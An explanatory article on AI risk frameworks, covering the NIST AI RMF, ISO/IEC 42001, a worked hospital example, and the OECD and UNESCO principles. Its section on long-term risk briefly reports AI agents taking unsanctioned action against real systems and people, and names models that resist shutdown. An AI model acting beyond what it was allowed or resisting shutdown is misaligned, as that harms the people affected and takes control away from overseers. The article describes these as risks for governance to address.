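# Voluntary and intergovernmental AI risk frameworks in public funding and long-term AI governance

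## What are AI risk frameworks, and who writes them?

An AI risk framework is a published set of principles, processes or commitments for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, standards bodies, international organisations and companies have published hundreds of them, most since 2015, and few have the force of law. Many share a definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted that wording, and the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty also take their definitions from the OECD.

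On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The new name refers to the same technology, though researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than any person.

### Basic terms

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but gives no formula for combining the two. If an agency uses AI to check benefit claims, a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly cutting off a thousand people gives the same expected number of victims as the certainty of wrongly cutting off one person, yet few officials would treat the two alike. NIST's definition includes good consequences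 as well as bad ones. The EU's AI Act defines risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

Risk management, in the standard wording that NIST quotes, means "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". For example, a hospital manages risk when it tests a triage system before use, has a nurse review the errors every week and decides in advance when to switch the system off.

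Risk tolerance is the level of risk an organisation or society is prepared to accept. A hospital may accept a scheduling tool that errs once in a hundred bookings but reject a dosing tool that errs once in ten thousand doses. The NIST AI RMF deliberately sets no level. An organisation can use the framework to rank its risks and record what it did about them, but it has to decide for itself how much risk is too much. Two developers can therefore both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same model. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where risk tolerance is unresolved.

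A principle states an aim but not how to achieve it. If the principle is that AI should be transparent, an agency could meet it by publishing its code, or merely by telling applicants that software scored them.

A standard is more specific. The formal definition, which the Croatian standards body HZN reproduces, is a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. For example, the A4 standard lets paper from one maker fit a printer from another. Most of the standards that matter for AI risk are voluntary, meaning that a standard does not by itself create a legal duty to follow it. Some are management system standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes and not how a product performs. A company can therefore meet ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known one for AI, and still sell a model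 that makes mistakes.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification in *Conformity assessment* as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A cloud company, for example, hires an outside auditor, who checks it against ISO/IEC 42001 and issues a certificate. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates itself. Accreditation bodies formally recognise the certifiers, and ISO notes that laws or contracts make certification compulsory in some industries.

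Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that bind those they address. For example, the EU's AI Act prohibits social scoring, and a company that does it faces a fine. Soft law consists of rules or commitments that create expectations but are not enforceable in court on their own. A government that ignores the OECD's Recommendation on AI may have to answer questions from other governments.

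Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI as of 2019, about 95 percent of them published since 2015 (Hadfield and Clark, *Regulatory Markets*, 2026). About a tenth were standards. In 2021 Gutierrez and Marchant predicted that soft law would remain the dominant form of AI governance for the foreseeable future, and the prediction has held up fairly well. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 instruments from jurisdictions that host no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. The sample includes the EU but not the United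 States or China, and the count doesn't measure how demanding each provision is.

### Who writes them, and for whom

Four kinds of author account for most of the frameworks. The table gives one or two examples of each.

| Author | Example | Addressee | Who settles the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical agency | NIST AI RMF | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | The agency, after public comment |
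| Standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | National standards bodies, by vote |
| International organisation | OECD and UNESCO Recommendations | Governments | Member states |
| Companies, with a government | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The companies that sign | The government and the signatories |

NIST belongs to the US Department of Commerce and has no power to regulate AI companies. Congress told it to write the framework in a 2020 statute. NIST began with a formal request for information, then held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. More than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* website, and NIST published the feedback. Anyone could comment, but nobody outside NIST had a vote. Large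 firms can more easily spare staff to write comments.

ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), vote on their standards. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, and the two organisations develop AI standards through a joint committee. Under ISO's procedure, a proposal first goes to a three-month ballot, where it needs support from a simple majority of the committee's participating members and a commitment from at least five of them to nominate experts. Those experts draft the text in a working group, acting as individuals rather than national delegates. The committee then comments on successive drafts until it reaches consensus on the technical content. All national members can then vote on the draft over three months, and later on the final text over two months. Each vote passes if at least two-thirds of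 the participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. For example, if a committee has 30 participating members and 40 countries vote, at least 20 of the 30 must vote in favour, and the text fails if 11 or more of the 40 vote against it.

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, see a "democratic deficit" in this arrangement. They argue that relying heavily on industry for technical standards moves questions of values, such as how much discrimination to tolerate or how to trade efficiency against public safety, away from anyone accountable to voters. ISO's procedure partly addresses this, because national members circulate the draft to a wide range of interested parties at home before they vote. But this happens after the committee has agreed on the technical content, when it is late to reopen a choice of values.

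In international organisations, delegates from member states usually negotiate a text until no government objects, and the organisation's governing body then adopts it. Businesses, trade unions and civil society groups advise the OECD, but *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out that its Recommendation on AI is addressed to governments. States that formally endorse an OECD Recommendation, including non-members, are called adherents, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts 47 adherents to this one. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also addresses its Recommendation on the ethics of AI to governments, while offering ethical guidance to companies. The UN acts through resolutions of the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat.

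The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote a treaty instead. Eleven states from outside the organisation joined the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues report that five were Latin American and the rest were high-income OECD members. No African state took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the treaty had opened for signature.

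Company pledges have the narrowest range of authors. For the accord of 29 September 2026, the leaders of large technology companies met the president at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. A pledge can also draw on a wider group, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did. Companies choose whether to sign the code, which came out of a months-long consultation in which the EU's AI Office heard from companies, industry groups, academics and civil society.

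Some texts fall between these kinds. A US executive order of June 2026 instructs federal agencies but only encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days.

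### Why governments choose non-binding texts

Officials and scholars most readily cite speed as the reason for using voluntary frameworks. Technology companies move faster than legislatures, which scholars call the pacing problem. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on the Council of Europe's work, lists soft law's advantages as flexibility, adaptability and quick implementation. The treaty that the Council later wrote illustrates how slow binding law can be. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications, three of them from member states. In March 2026 it was still not in force, although 18 countries and the EU had signed it.

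Voluntary texts are not always quick to write, however, because agreement among many experts and countries takes time whether or not the result is binding. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal in 2021 to enactment in 2024. The voluntary technical standards that go with the Act are projected to take about as long, with European standards bodies starting work in May 2023 and expected to finish in 2026.

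Uncertainty about the technology is probably the better reason. Medicines regulators can draw on centuries of experience with testing and statistics. But Hadfield and Clark write that the methods for predicting and constraining an AI system's behaviour largely do not exist yet, so a legislature would often not know what to put in a precise requirement. A softer text lets governments start with a process or an aim and revise it as they learn.

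Governments also disagree with one another. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that non-binding commitments let states keep more sovereignty and give them time to learn, and that these benefits more than make up for the main weakness, which is that such commitments put less pressure on states to comply. That judgement was optimistic, since nearly all the texts were less than five years old at the time. Disagreement between governments has not eased since. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues set out to test, contends that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. If that is right, other states must often choose between a non-binding text that includes the United States and a binding one that leaves it out.

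Finally, much of the industry prefers voluntary rules. Google wrote in 2019 that self-regulation and co-regulation had been "largely successful at curbing inopportune AI use". The companies do not all agree on how far voluntary rules should go. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the 2026 accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports.

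### Milestones, 2019 to 2026

- May 2019: the OECD adopts its Recommendation on AI.
- November 2021: UNESCO's member states adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- January 2023: NIST publishes the AI RMF.
- July 2023: seven US companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- December 2023: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001.
- May 2024: companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
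- June 2024: the EU enacts the AI Act.
- September 2024: the Council of Europe opens its AI treaty for signature in Vilnius, and the UN adopts the Global Digital Compact.
- July 2025: the EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- August 2025: the UN General Assembly establishes a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
- June 2026: President Trump signs the executive order on early access to advanced models.
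- September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

### Two meanings of "long-term"

People who ask whether such texts can govern AI in the long term may want to know whether a rule will still work after decades of new technology and new governments. NIST planned for this by calling its framework a "living document", numbering the versions and promising a formal review by 2028. A revision is already under way.

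Others mean severe risks from future systems, such as models that help someone build a biological weapon or that resist shutdown. The phrase is a little misleading here, since these systems may arrive soon. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

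Long-term governance, in the full sense, has to address severe risks and remain useful over time, but a single rule may do only one of these. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and a 2025 California law uses a threshold of 10^26. Both thresholds are aimed at severe risks, but they could be out of date within a few years if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. A principle of fairness may last for decades without addressing the risk of a model that resists shutdown.

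The two aims also favour different instruments. Soft law is easy to revise, which helps a text to last. Severe risks call for compliance from every frontier developer, including reluctant ones, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that those who propose thresholds and regulations for advanced AI mostly want treaties to enforce them. Their critics reply that states will not ratify and implement such treaties in the short to medium term, and recommend soft law within existing institutions. As a compromise, some proposals call for treaties between just two states, which may be easier to conclude.

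## What do voluntary risk-management standards ask an organisation to do?

The two main voluntary standards for managing AI risk, the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, describe how an organisation should reach and record its decisions about AI. Their main weakness is that they do not specify how well a system has to perform. The NIST AI RMF is free to download, while ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001. Of the two, an organisation can obtain a certificate only for ISO/IEC 42001.

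### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The first part of the NIST AI RMF describes the goal, trustworthy AI, and lists its seven characteristics (NIST, 2023). The table pairs these characteristics with invented examples of failure.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system does its intended job, and goes on doing it under stated conditions | A crop-disease app that learned from studio photographs fails in muddy fields |
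| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | A warehouse robot keeps moving when dust covers its camera |
| Secure and resilient | The system keeps out unauthorised users and recovers from unexpected events | An attacker slips false records into the training data |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it, and someone answers for its results | A rejected tenant cannot find out who approved the screening software |
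| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means | A loan officer sees a score of 0.31 and cannot tell what lowered it |
| Privacy-enhanced | The design protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal data | A chatbot reveals a home address from its training data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation looks for harmful bias and discrimination and reduces them | A speech recogniser makes twice as many errors with one accent |

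NIST treats validity and reliability as a precondition for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system that gives wrong answers is therefore not trustworthy, even if it keeps those answers confidential.

Fairness in this scheme means more than equal error rates, because a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities. NIST distinguishes bias from institutions and society, bias from data and algorithms (often because a sample is unrepresentative), and bias in how people interpret a system's output. All three can occur without anyone intending to discriminate.

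The characteristics can also conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST tells organisations to settle such conflicts openly and justify the result, but it gives no rule for doing so. It acknowledges that analysis can identify a tradeoff without showing how to resolve it.

### The four functions

In the second part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

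Govern (6 categories, 19 subcategories) concerns the whole organisation. Under Govern 2.3, "executive leadership of the organization takes responsibility for decisions about risks". Other subcategories cover an inventory of AI systems, staff training, the safe retirement of old systems and a fallback for when a supplier's data or AI fails. Govern 3 covers workforce diversity. According to a notice at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, so this category may be removed in the current revision.

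Under Map (5 categories, 18 subcategories), the organisation establishes what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. It estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and the views of outsiders. It also states how much risk it will accept. By the end it should know enough to decide whether to build or buy the system at all.

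Measure (4 categories, 22 subcategories) is the largest function. Thirteen of its subcategories belong to a single category, which covers testing for the characteristics in the table above. Under Measure 2.6, one of the most demanding, the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is whatever remains after the organisation has taken its precautions. Under Measure 1.1, the organisation records which risks it cannot or will not measure. NIST notes that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk and that people can game the measures that exist. NIST was taking comments until 6 October 2026 on a separate draft framework for evaluating AI systems.

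Under Manage (4 categories, 13 subcategories), the organisation uses the findings to rank its risks and decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also considers whether a method without AI would work instead. Manage 2.4 calls for a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and for someone to be responsible for doing so.

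NIST words the subcategories as results rather than instructions. Map 1.5, for example, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", without specifying who determines them or how strict they should be. NIST also stresses that the list is not a checklist. Most users would start with Govern and then Map, but they can take the functions in any order, repeat them as the system changes, and pick only the subcategories that suit their resources. A company's statement that it follows the NIST AI RMF is therefore weak evidence by itself, because a firm that applied ten subcategories could say the same as one that applied all 72.

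The Playbook, an online companion to the framework, suggests actions for achieving each result. It is also voluntary, and users can assemble their own guidance from its suggestions. NIST planned to work comments into the Playbook twice a year, much more often than it revises the framework itself.

### Profiles for particular technologies and sectors

A profile is a version of the NIST AI RMF adapted to one technology, sector or use. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile, covers models that produce text, images, video and other content. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

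- Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for such weapons.
- Confabulation: false content that a model presents with confidence, often called hallucination.
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content: including recommendations to self-harm or break the law.
- Data privacy: leaks, unauthorised use or de-anonymisation of personal data.
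- Environmental impacts: damage from the heavy computing that training and running models require.
- Harmful bias or homogenisation: discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
- Human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much, avoiding it without good reason or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
- Information integrity: cheaper production of misleading content, including large disinformation campaigns.
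- Information security: easier hacking, and new ways to attack the AI system itself.
- Intellectual property: copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets.
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content: including synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent.
- Value chain and component integration: data or software from third parties that nobody vetted properly or can trace.

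The rest of the profile suggests actions under the four functions. They cover the 12 risks unevenly because the public working group that advised NIST concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-release testing and incident disclosure. NIST also limited the profile to risks that had empirical evidence at the time, leaving out speculative risks from future systems, so parts of it are now dated. In July 2024 NIST cited studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine, but those studies tested models that are now more than two years old.

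A profile for critical infrastructure is at an earlier stage. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced it in *Concept Note* on 7 April 2026, and ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transportation among the sectors it will cover. The profile is meant to help operators tell their developers and suppliers what makes an AI system trustworthy enough to use, in terms they can act on. For example, an electricity company might want an AI agent that responds to cyberattacks on its own, but only within limits the company has tested.

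Sheh and Stanley stress properties that engineers already expect of industrial equipment. One is deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same output. Another is graceful degradation, where a system under strain loses some functions and warns its supervisors instead of failing all at once. Deterministic behaviour is hard to get from a language model, whose output is usually partly random. The note doesn't resolve this difficulty and is still a plan with no requirements. Sheh and Stanley ask operators to send in use cases, sources of confusion and existing rules that the profile should match.

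### ISO/IEC 42001 and certification

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical edition of ISO/IEC 42001, and in March 2026 the European standards body CEN adopted ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), again the same text, as a European standard. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements:

- Clause 4, context: the organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers, and whether it acts as a developer, provider or user of AI.
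- Clause 5, leadership: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: the organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks, decides how to treat them and sets objectives.
- Clause 7, support: it provides money, competent staff and controlled documents.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the plans, and repeats the assessments at planned intervals or when something important changes.
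- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it monitors results, audits itself and reports to top management.
- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects failures to meet the requirements and removes their causes.

These clause numbers match those in ISO's other management system standards, such as the ones for quality and information security. A company that already runs one of those systems can extend it to AI without building a second one.

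Under Clause 6, which contains most of the substantive requirements, the organisation writes its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then assesses how likely each risk is and what it could do to the organisation, to individuals and to societies, using a method that gives comparable results when repeated. A separate impact assessment covers only the effects on individuals and societies, and must include foreseeable misuse. This is useful because an organisation's own losses can be a poor measure of the harm to others. For example, a bank loses little by wrongly turning down a few good borrowers, each of whom may lose the chance to buy a house.

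Next the organisation chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them under nine headings, from AI policy to relations with suppliers and customers. One requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with an AI system. Another requires event logs, at least while the system is in use. A third requires the organisation to record where its data came from.

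An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding each control. A retailer that buys a finished chatbot might exclude the control on preparing data, because it trains no models. Designated managers then approve the plan and accept the residual risk. Annex B gives guidance on each control, for example that a channel for raising concerns should protect its users from reprisals. An organisation doesn't have to justify departing from this guidance.

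Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, an organisation's first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the main documents, such as the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and judge whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people do what the documents describe. The auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. The organisation must correct major nonconformities before it is certified, but needs only an acceptable plan for correcting minor ones. A reference page, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, describes a three-year cycle with a lighter surveillance audit each year.

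### ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment but leaves the detailed method to the organisation. For guidance on the method, it refers to ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, which adapts ISO 31000, a general guide for any kind of organisation.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Under its process, an organisation first sets the scope, the context and the criteria for judging risks. It then identifies what could happen, analyses the likelihood and consequences, compares the result with its criteria and decides how to treat the risks. Throughout, it consults the people concerned, monitors the risks and keeps records.

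ISO/IEC 23894 keeps these steps and adds advice on AI to each. When an organisation identifies risks, for example, it considers sources that a general guide wouldn't mention, such as a high degree of automation, opaque models or flaws in training data. ISO/IEC 23894 also links the steps to the stages of an AI system's life, since a risk may appear only once the system is in use. ISO 31000 starts from the organisation's own objectives, but ISO/IEC 23894 also describes how to analyse effects on individuals and societies, as the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001 notes. Both standards offer guidance rather than requirements, so an organisation cannot be certified against either.

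### Worked example: a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every hour, the model uses each patient's vital signs and laboratory results to estimate their risk, and it alerts a nurse when the risk passes a cut-off. The numbers in this example are invented.

**Govern.** The hospital lists the model in its inventory of AI systems and makes the head of intensive care responsible for it. The contract requires the vendor to notify the hospital of every update. The wards keep their old paper checklist in case the vendor's servers fail.

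**Map.** The team records that an alert should prompt a nurse to examine the patient and never start treatment automatically. A missed case can kill a patient, while false alarms waste nurses' time and, if there are too many, lead nurses to ignore the alerts. With the paper checklist, nurses have been catching 65 percent of cases in time. To set its risk tolerance, the hospital therefore requires the model to catch at least 75 percent of cases overall and at least 70 percent in each ethnic group, with no more than four false alarms for every true one.

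**Measure.** For three months the model runs without showing staff its alerts. Of 10,000 patients, 400 develop sepsis. The model flags 320 of them, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases caught) is 80 percent. It also flags 960 of the 9,600 patients without sepsis, so three out of four alerts are false.

Sensitivity is 68 percent for Black patients and 84 percent for everyone else, a gap the overall figure doesn't show. With groups of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is about 6 to 26 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible cause is the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures blood oxygen and can read too high on dark skin.

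**Manage.** The model doesn't meet the limit for Black patients, so the hospital can't switch it on as it stands. The vendor lowers the cut-off for everyone and rescores the same 10,000 patients.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Hospital's limit | First cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases caught, all patients | At least 75% | 320 of 400 (80%) | 344 of 400 (86%) |
| Cases caught, Black patients | At least 70% | 68 of 100 (68%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |
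| Cases caught, other patients | At least 70% | 252 of 300 (84%) | 268 of 300 (89%) |
| False alarms | At most 4 per true alarm | 960 (3 per true alarm) | 1,376 (4 per true alarm) |

The lower cut-off meets every limit, though only just for false alarms. It catches 24 more cases but raises 416 more false alarms, about 17 for each extra case. A 13-point gap between the groups remains. Because the hospital chose the cut-off to fit earlier patients, it confirms the figures on new ones before turning the alerts on.

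It also decides in advance when to withdraw the model. Each month a team reviews patient records, including a sample from patients who had no alert, because the alerts alone can't reveal missed cases. If sensitivity over three months falls below 70 percent, the head of intensive care switches the model off and the wards return to the checklist. In the ninth month a new laboratory analyser starts reporting one blood test in different units, and sensitivity drops to 67 percent. The model is switched off, even though it is still slightly better than the checklist.

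Real monitoring would be messier than this, because once nurses act on the alerts, early treatment may prevent some cases from developing fully and make correct alerts look false.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would approach the same model through the hospital's records. The auditor might ask for:

- the document that defines the scope of the management system, to confirm that it includes the sepsis alert;
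- the risk criteria, and the name of the manager who accepted the remaining gap between groups;
- the impact assessment, including any special needs of children and older patients;
- the statement of applicability and, if the hospital excluded controls on training data because the vendor trained the model, the contract that makes the vendor responsible for them;
- the test plan, the acceptable error rates, the results and the signed approval to go live;
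- the event logs and the monthly reviews;
- the channels through which patients can report harm and staff can raise concerns;
- the file on the ninth month, with the cause of the fault, the correction and a check for similar faults in other systems;
- the latest internal audit and the minutes of top management's review.

The hospital had promised a minimum sensitivity for each group, but its rule for withdrawal covers only overall sensitivity. A sharp auditor would notice this and ask how anyone would find out if sensitivity for Black patients fell again.

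### What the standards leave open

If the hospital had planned twelve monthly reviews and held eleven, the auditor would probably record a nonconformity, even if the model had worked perfectly all year. But if the hospital had held all twelve and set its minimum sensitivity at 50 percent, with a written reason and a manager's approval, the model could miss half of all sepsis cases and perform worse than the paper checklist. The standard contains no minimum figure that the auditor could cite against this. Annex B does advise organisations setting such limits to consider how well existing methods without AI perform, so the auditor could ask for an explanation, although this advice is only guidance.

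The hospital also made choices that neither standard helps with. It set a minimum for each group but no maximum gap between groups. If it had capped the gap at 10 points, it would have had to reject the model at both cut-offs. It also accepted about 17 false alarms for each extra case caught, which a hospital with fewer nurses might have refused. These choices are partly value judgements, and the standards leave them to each organisation's managers, who may benefit from a lenient answer. This extends the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark describe.

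The NIST AI RMF contains one rule about when to stop. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. This is stronger than anything in the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. But the organisation alone decides whether a risk is catastrophic and when it is managed sufficiently. NIST also admits that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives.

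Defenders of the standards reply that no general text could set thresholds for every use. A sensitivity of 75 percent may be reasonable for a sepsis alert that supplements nurses, but it would be far too low for a system that replaced them, and it has no obvious meaning for a chatbot that drafts letters. NIST describes acceptable risk as "highly contextual and application and use-case specific" and expects it to change as systems and norms change. It tells organisations to follow existing limits in their sector or profession, and to define a reasonable tolerance of their own only where there are none. ISO/IEC 42001 is based on the same reasoning; according to its notes, even the definition of risk varies between industries.

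This reply is right about general standards, because a single set of numbers would be too strict for some uses, too lax for others, and soon out of date. It also works fairly well in fields such as medicine, where a regulator can supply the missing limits. It is much less convincing for general-purpose chatbots and AI agents, which don't belong to any one sector. NIST bases a profile on the risk tolerance of whoever uses it, so the Generative AI Profile also leaves the limits to the organisation, even though profiles seem the natural place for more specific ones. Binding thresholds have to come from elsewhere, such as a law that cites one of these standards and adds its own limits, or a contract in which a buyer sets them.

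The process still has value without them. The hospital found the gap between its patients only because it tested each group separately, and it could switch the model off quickly because it had already decided when to do so. The records would also let an outsider challenge the limits the hospital chose, but neither standard requires the hospital to publish those records. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so patients may see that the hospital is certified but be unable to find out how many missed cases it considers acceptable.

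## What do intergovernmental principles ask governments to do?

The OECD and UNESCO ask governments to support AI research, adapt their laws, train workers and assess AI's effects on rights and the environment. Neither sets minimum performance standards for AI systems or can penalise a government that does nothing. States have also issued joint declarations at four AI summits since 2023, but most of these declarations are shorter and less specific than the OECD and UNESCO principles.

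### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Like all OECD Recommendations, it is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment that the OECD expects adherents to do their best to implement.

It contains two separate lists of five items. The first list consists of principles for everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI, which adherents agree to promote:

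- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
- Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: organisations should respect these throughout a system's life and build in safeguards such as human oversight.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI, and those it harms should get enough information to challenge the result.
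- Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable risks.
- Accountability: organisations should answer for their systems, keep traceable records of data and decisions, and manage risks at every phase.

The second list consists of recommendations to governments:

- Invest in AI research and development, and encourage private investment.
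- Foster access to data, computing power and other resources for trustworthy AI.
- Shape a policy environment in which developers can test systems under controlled conditions, and review existing rules.
- Build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market.
- Co-operate with other countries, including on technical standards and comparable statistics.

Much of the second list concerns promoting AI, so a government could satisfy a good deal of it with an ordinary industrial policy. The wording also varies in strength. Governments "should take steps" to ensure a fair transition for workers, but they only "should consider" long-term public investment in research.

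The OECD revised its 2019 definition of an AI system in November 2023. Under the new definition, a system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit", the system infers from its input how to produce outputs, and the possible outputs now include "content". The word "implicit" matters for language models, which pick up many of their aims from training data without anyone writing them down. The addition of "content" clarifies that the definition covers generative AI. The OECD also noted that systems differ in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The definition is deliberately broad and covers a spam filter as well as the most capable model, so a government still has to decide which systems need strict rules.

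In May 2024 ministers revised the OECD's AI principles. The most important addition for severe risks is that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or, in the words of the OECD's summary, "exhibits undesired behaviour", although only "as appropriate". Safeguards now have to address misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. Ministers also added passages on misinformation, environmental sustainability and co-operation with suppliers, and specified more closely what organisations should disclose. They moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. The responsible OECD committee must report on the Recommendation again within five years of the revision and at least every ten years after that, which is a long interval given how quickly AI changes.

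The OECD's AI website also gives the figure of 47 adherents, but this may be one too low. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) describes Saudi Arabia as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, which would make 48 with the OECD's 38 members. The counts may differ because some include the EU.

The principles spread further through the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, which are not adherents. In June 2019, G20 ministers reproduced both of the OECD's lists in an annex to their statement, and G20 leaders welcomed the result at the Osaka summit. The ministers "supported" the five principles but only "took note" of the recommendations to governments. China and Russia thus endorsed the OECD's values for AI but not its policy advice. The G20 annex keeps the 2019 wording, which lacks the passage on overriding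 a system.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is longer and more ambitious, and is also voluntary. UNESCO declined to give a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology, as the OECD's did in 2023.

The text starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles follow. Several resemble the OECD's, but the principle of proportionality is more demanding, because anyone who wants to use AI should first justify using it at all. The method should suit a legitimate aim, respect human rights and rest on rigorous science. A human should make the final decision when it is hard to reverse or may involve life and death.

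UNESCO then covers eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international co-operation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being. It promised two tools to help governments act on them.

In the readiness assessment, officials and experts review a country's laws, infrastructure, economy, education and culture to find out what it lacks before it can apply the Recommendation. The assessment has no pass mark. Many countries carried one out in 2024, according to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, and UNESCO published Saudi Arabia's that December.

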